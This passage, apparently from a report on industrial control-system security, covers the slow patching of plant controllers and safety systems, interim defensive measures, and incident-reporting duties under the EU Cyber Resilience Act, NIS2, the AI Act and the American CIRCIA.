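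Even when a fix exists, installing it is slow. The agencies tell owners to first test every update on separate equipment and check that it works with everything else connected to the controller. For a safety system, IEC 61511 also requires engineers to analyse how a modification could affect safety before they make it. This caution is reasonable, because changes after start-up caused one in five of the failures in HSE's study of control-system incidents. After these checks, installation usually waits for a planned shutdown.

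Engineers have to repeat the safety checks after a fix. Suppose one update in a hundred stops the safety system from closing the steam valve, and nobody tests the system for a year. The update alone would add 0.01 to the PFD for that year, doubling it. A full proof test before the steam comes back on would catch most of these mistakes. Engineers also need to repeat any mathematical proof that covered the old program and make a new trusted copy. Without the new copy, the next comparison will flag the fix as tampering.

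### Running with a known flaw

Until the shutdown, the plant has to operate with a weakness that attackers may know about. The FBI's guide cites research that found attackers begin scanning for a newly announced flaw within 15 minutes. The plant should decide on its interim measures in advance, although scanning for a flaw isn't the same as breaking in.

Disconnecting the controller is usually the best of these measures, and it should be cut off from the office network as well as the internet. Where the office needs production data, the agencies suggest a one-way gateway, a device that physically lets data out but not in. Staff can also turn off functions the controller doesn't need, allow only one workstation to program it, and check that its key is not in the programming position. The agencies advise first fixing controllers that are reachable from the internet or in the buffer zone, which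 makes sense because a flaw in an isolated controller is much harder to exploit.

None of this stops someone who connects an infected laptop to the controller during maintenance, but a physical measure can limit the harm. The vessel's engineers could fit the steam pipe with a metal plate that has a small hole in it, so that even a fully open valve lets in no more steam than the relief valve can vent. Each batch would take longer to heat, which may be acceptable for six months.

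Interim measures have drawbacks. Disconnecting the compressor's manufacturer closes a route for attackers, but it also shuts out the person most likely to notice a failing bearing. Staff should record each measure with an owner and an end date, as they would a temporary override, or someone will eventually reconnect the manufacturer without checking whether the fix is in place.

### European law

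*Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies used to share information about flaws mostly by choice. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has made some of this sharing compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of connected hardware and software have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, an early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

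If the vessel's owner tells the controller's manufacturer at 9 a.m. on Monday that an intruder has used a flaw, the warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the fix takes three months, the 14-day period won't start until then. These deadlines apply to reporting, so they don't require the vessel's owner to install the fix sooner.

According to TechTarget, manufacturers do not have to report a flaw they patch before anyone exploits it. This exempts most of the flaws that defenders find with AI, if they are fixed in time. Reports go to national response teams and normally to the EU's cybersecurity agency. A team may delay sharing a report in exceptional cases, which seems wise because a list of exploited, unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an attacker.

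Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the Act's reporting duty also covers products already on the market. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that this duty continues after a product's support period, but the duty to deal with flaws does not. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes manufacturers as responsible throughout a product's operational life, but Addleshaw Goddard relies on the Commission's guidance of July 2026, which is more specific. A manufacturer may therefore have to report that attackers are exploiting a 20-year-old controller without having to repair it. The owner would then have to keep the interim measures in place until the plant replaced the controller.

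NIS2, an EU directive, applies to operators rather than manufacturers. It covers 18 critical sectors, including energy, health and transport, according to O’Keeffe (2026), in *Ireland to be referred to EU Court of Justice*. Operators must report incidents in stages. NIS2 takes effect through national laws, and the Commission has referred Ireland, France, Spain and the Netherlands to the EU's court for not fully adopting it, according to Kitson (2026), in *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay*. Identical plants on either side of a border may therefore have different duties. Changes to NIS2 are under discussion, but they are more likely to be adopted in 2027 than in 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU NIS2 update* (2026), and countries would then have a year to implement them.

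Most of the AI Act's duties relevant to AI inside plants don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of products that already have their own EU safety laws. Annex III doesn't list chemical plants, so AI on the heated vessel would probably come under the later date, if at all, as part of the vessel's pressure equipment.

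The regulation also narrows what counts as a safety component. It now excludes AI that a plant uses only to improve performance or convenience, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out. A program that recommends steam settings to save energy could fit either description. Its supplier might argue that a failure would endanger nobody because the safety system would shut off the steam. The definition doesn't specify whether to consider other safeguards, and the answer could determine whether much of the AI in chemical plants has to meet the high-risk rules.

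AI already in use before these dates is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to sell before the rules apply, and owners a reason to avoid major changes afterwards, including some that might make the AI safer.

### American law

The closest American counterpart to the European reporting duties is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Once its final rule takes effect, the operators it covers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule, which was still under White House review on 10 November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal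 civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Others can report voluntarily, and CISA can protect what they submit from disclosure.

| Law | Applies to | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Reporting since 11 September 2026, full product rules from December 2027 |
| NIS2 | Operators in 18 sectors | Report incidents in stages | Depends on national law, with four countries referred to court |
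| AI Act | Makers and users of high-risk AI | Meet the requirements for high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| CIRCIA | American critical infrastructure operators | Report incidents and ransom payments | Final rule under review on 10 November 2026 |

American operators may still have reporting duties to other agencies. Some energy companies, for example, have to report incidents to the Department of Energy. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. Many commenters on the draft of CIRCIA asked for closer alignment with these existing rules. At a small waterworks, the only person who understands the controllers might have to fill in the forms while trying to get the pumps running again.
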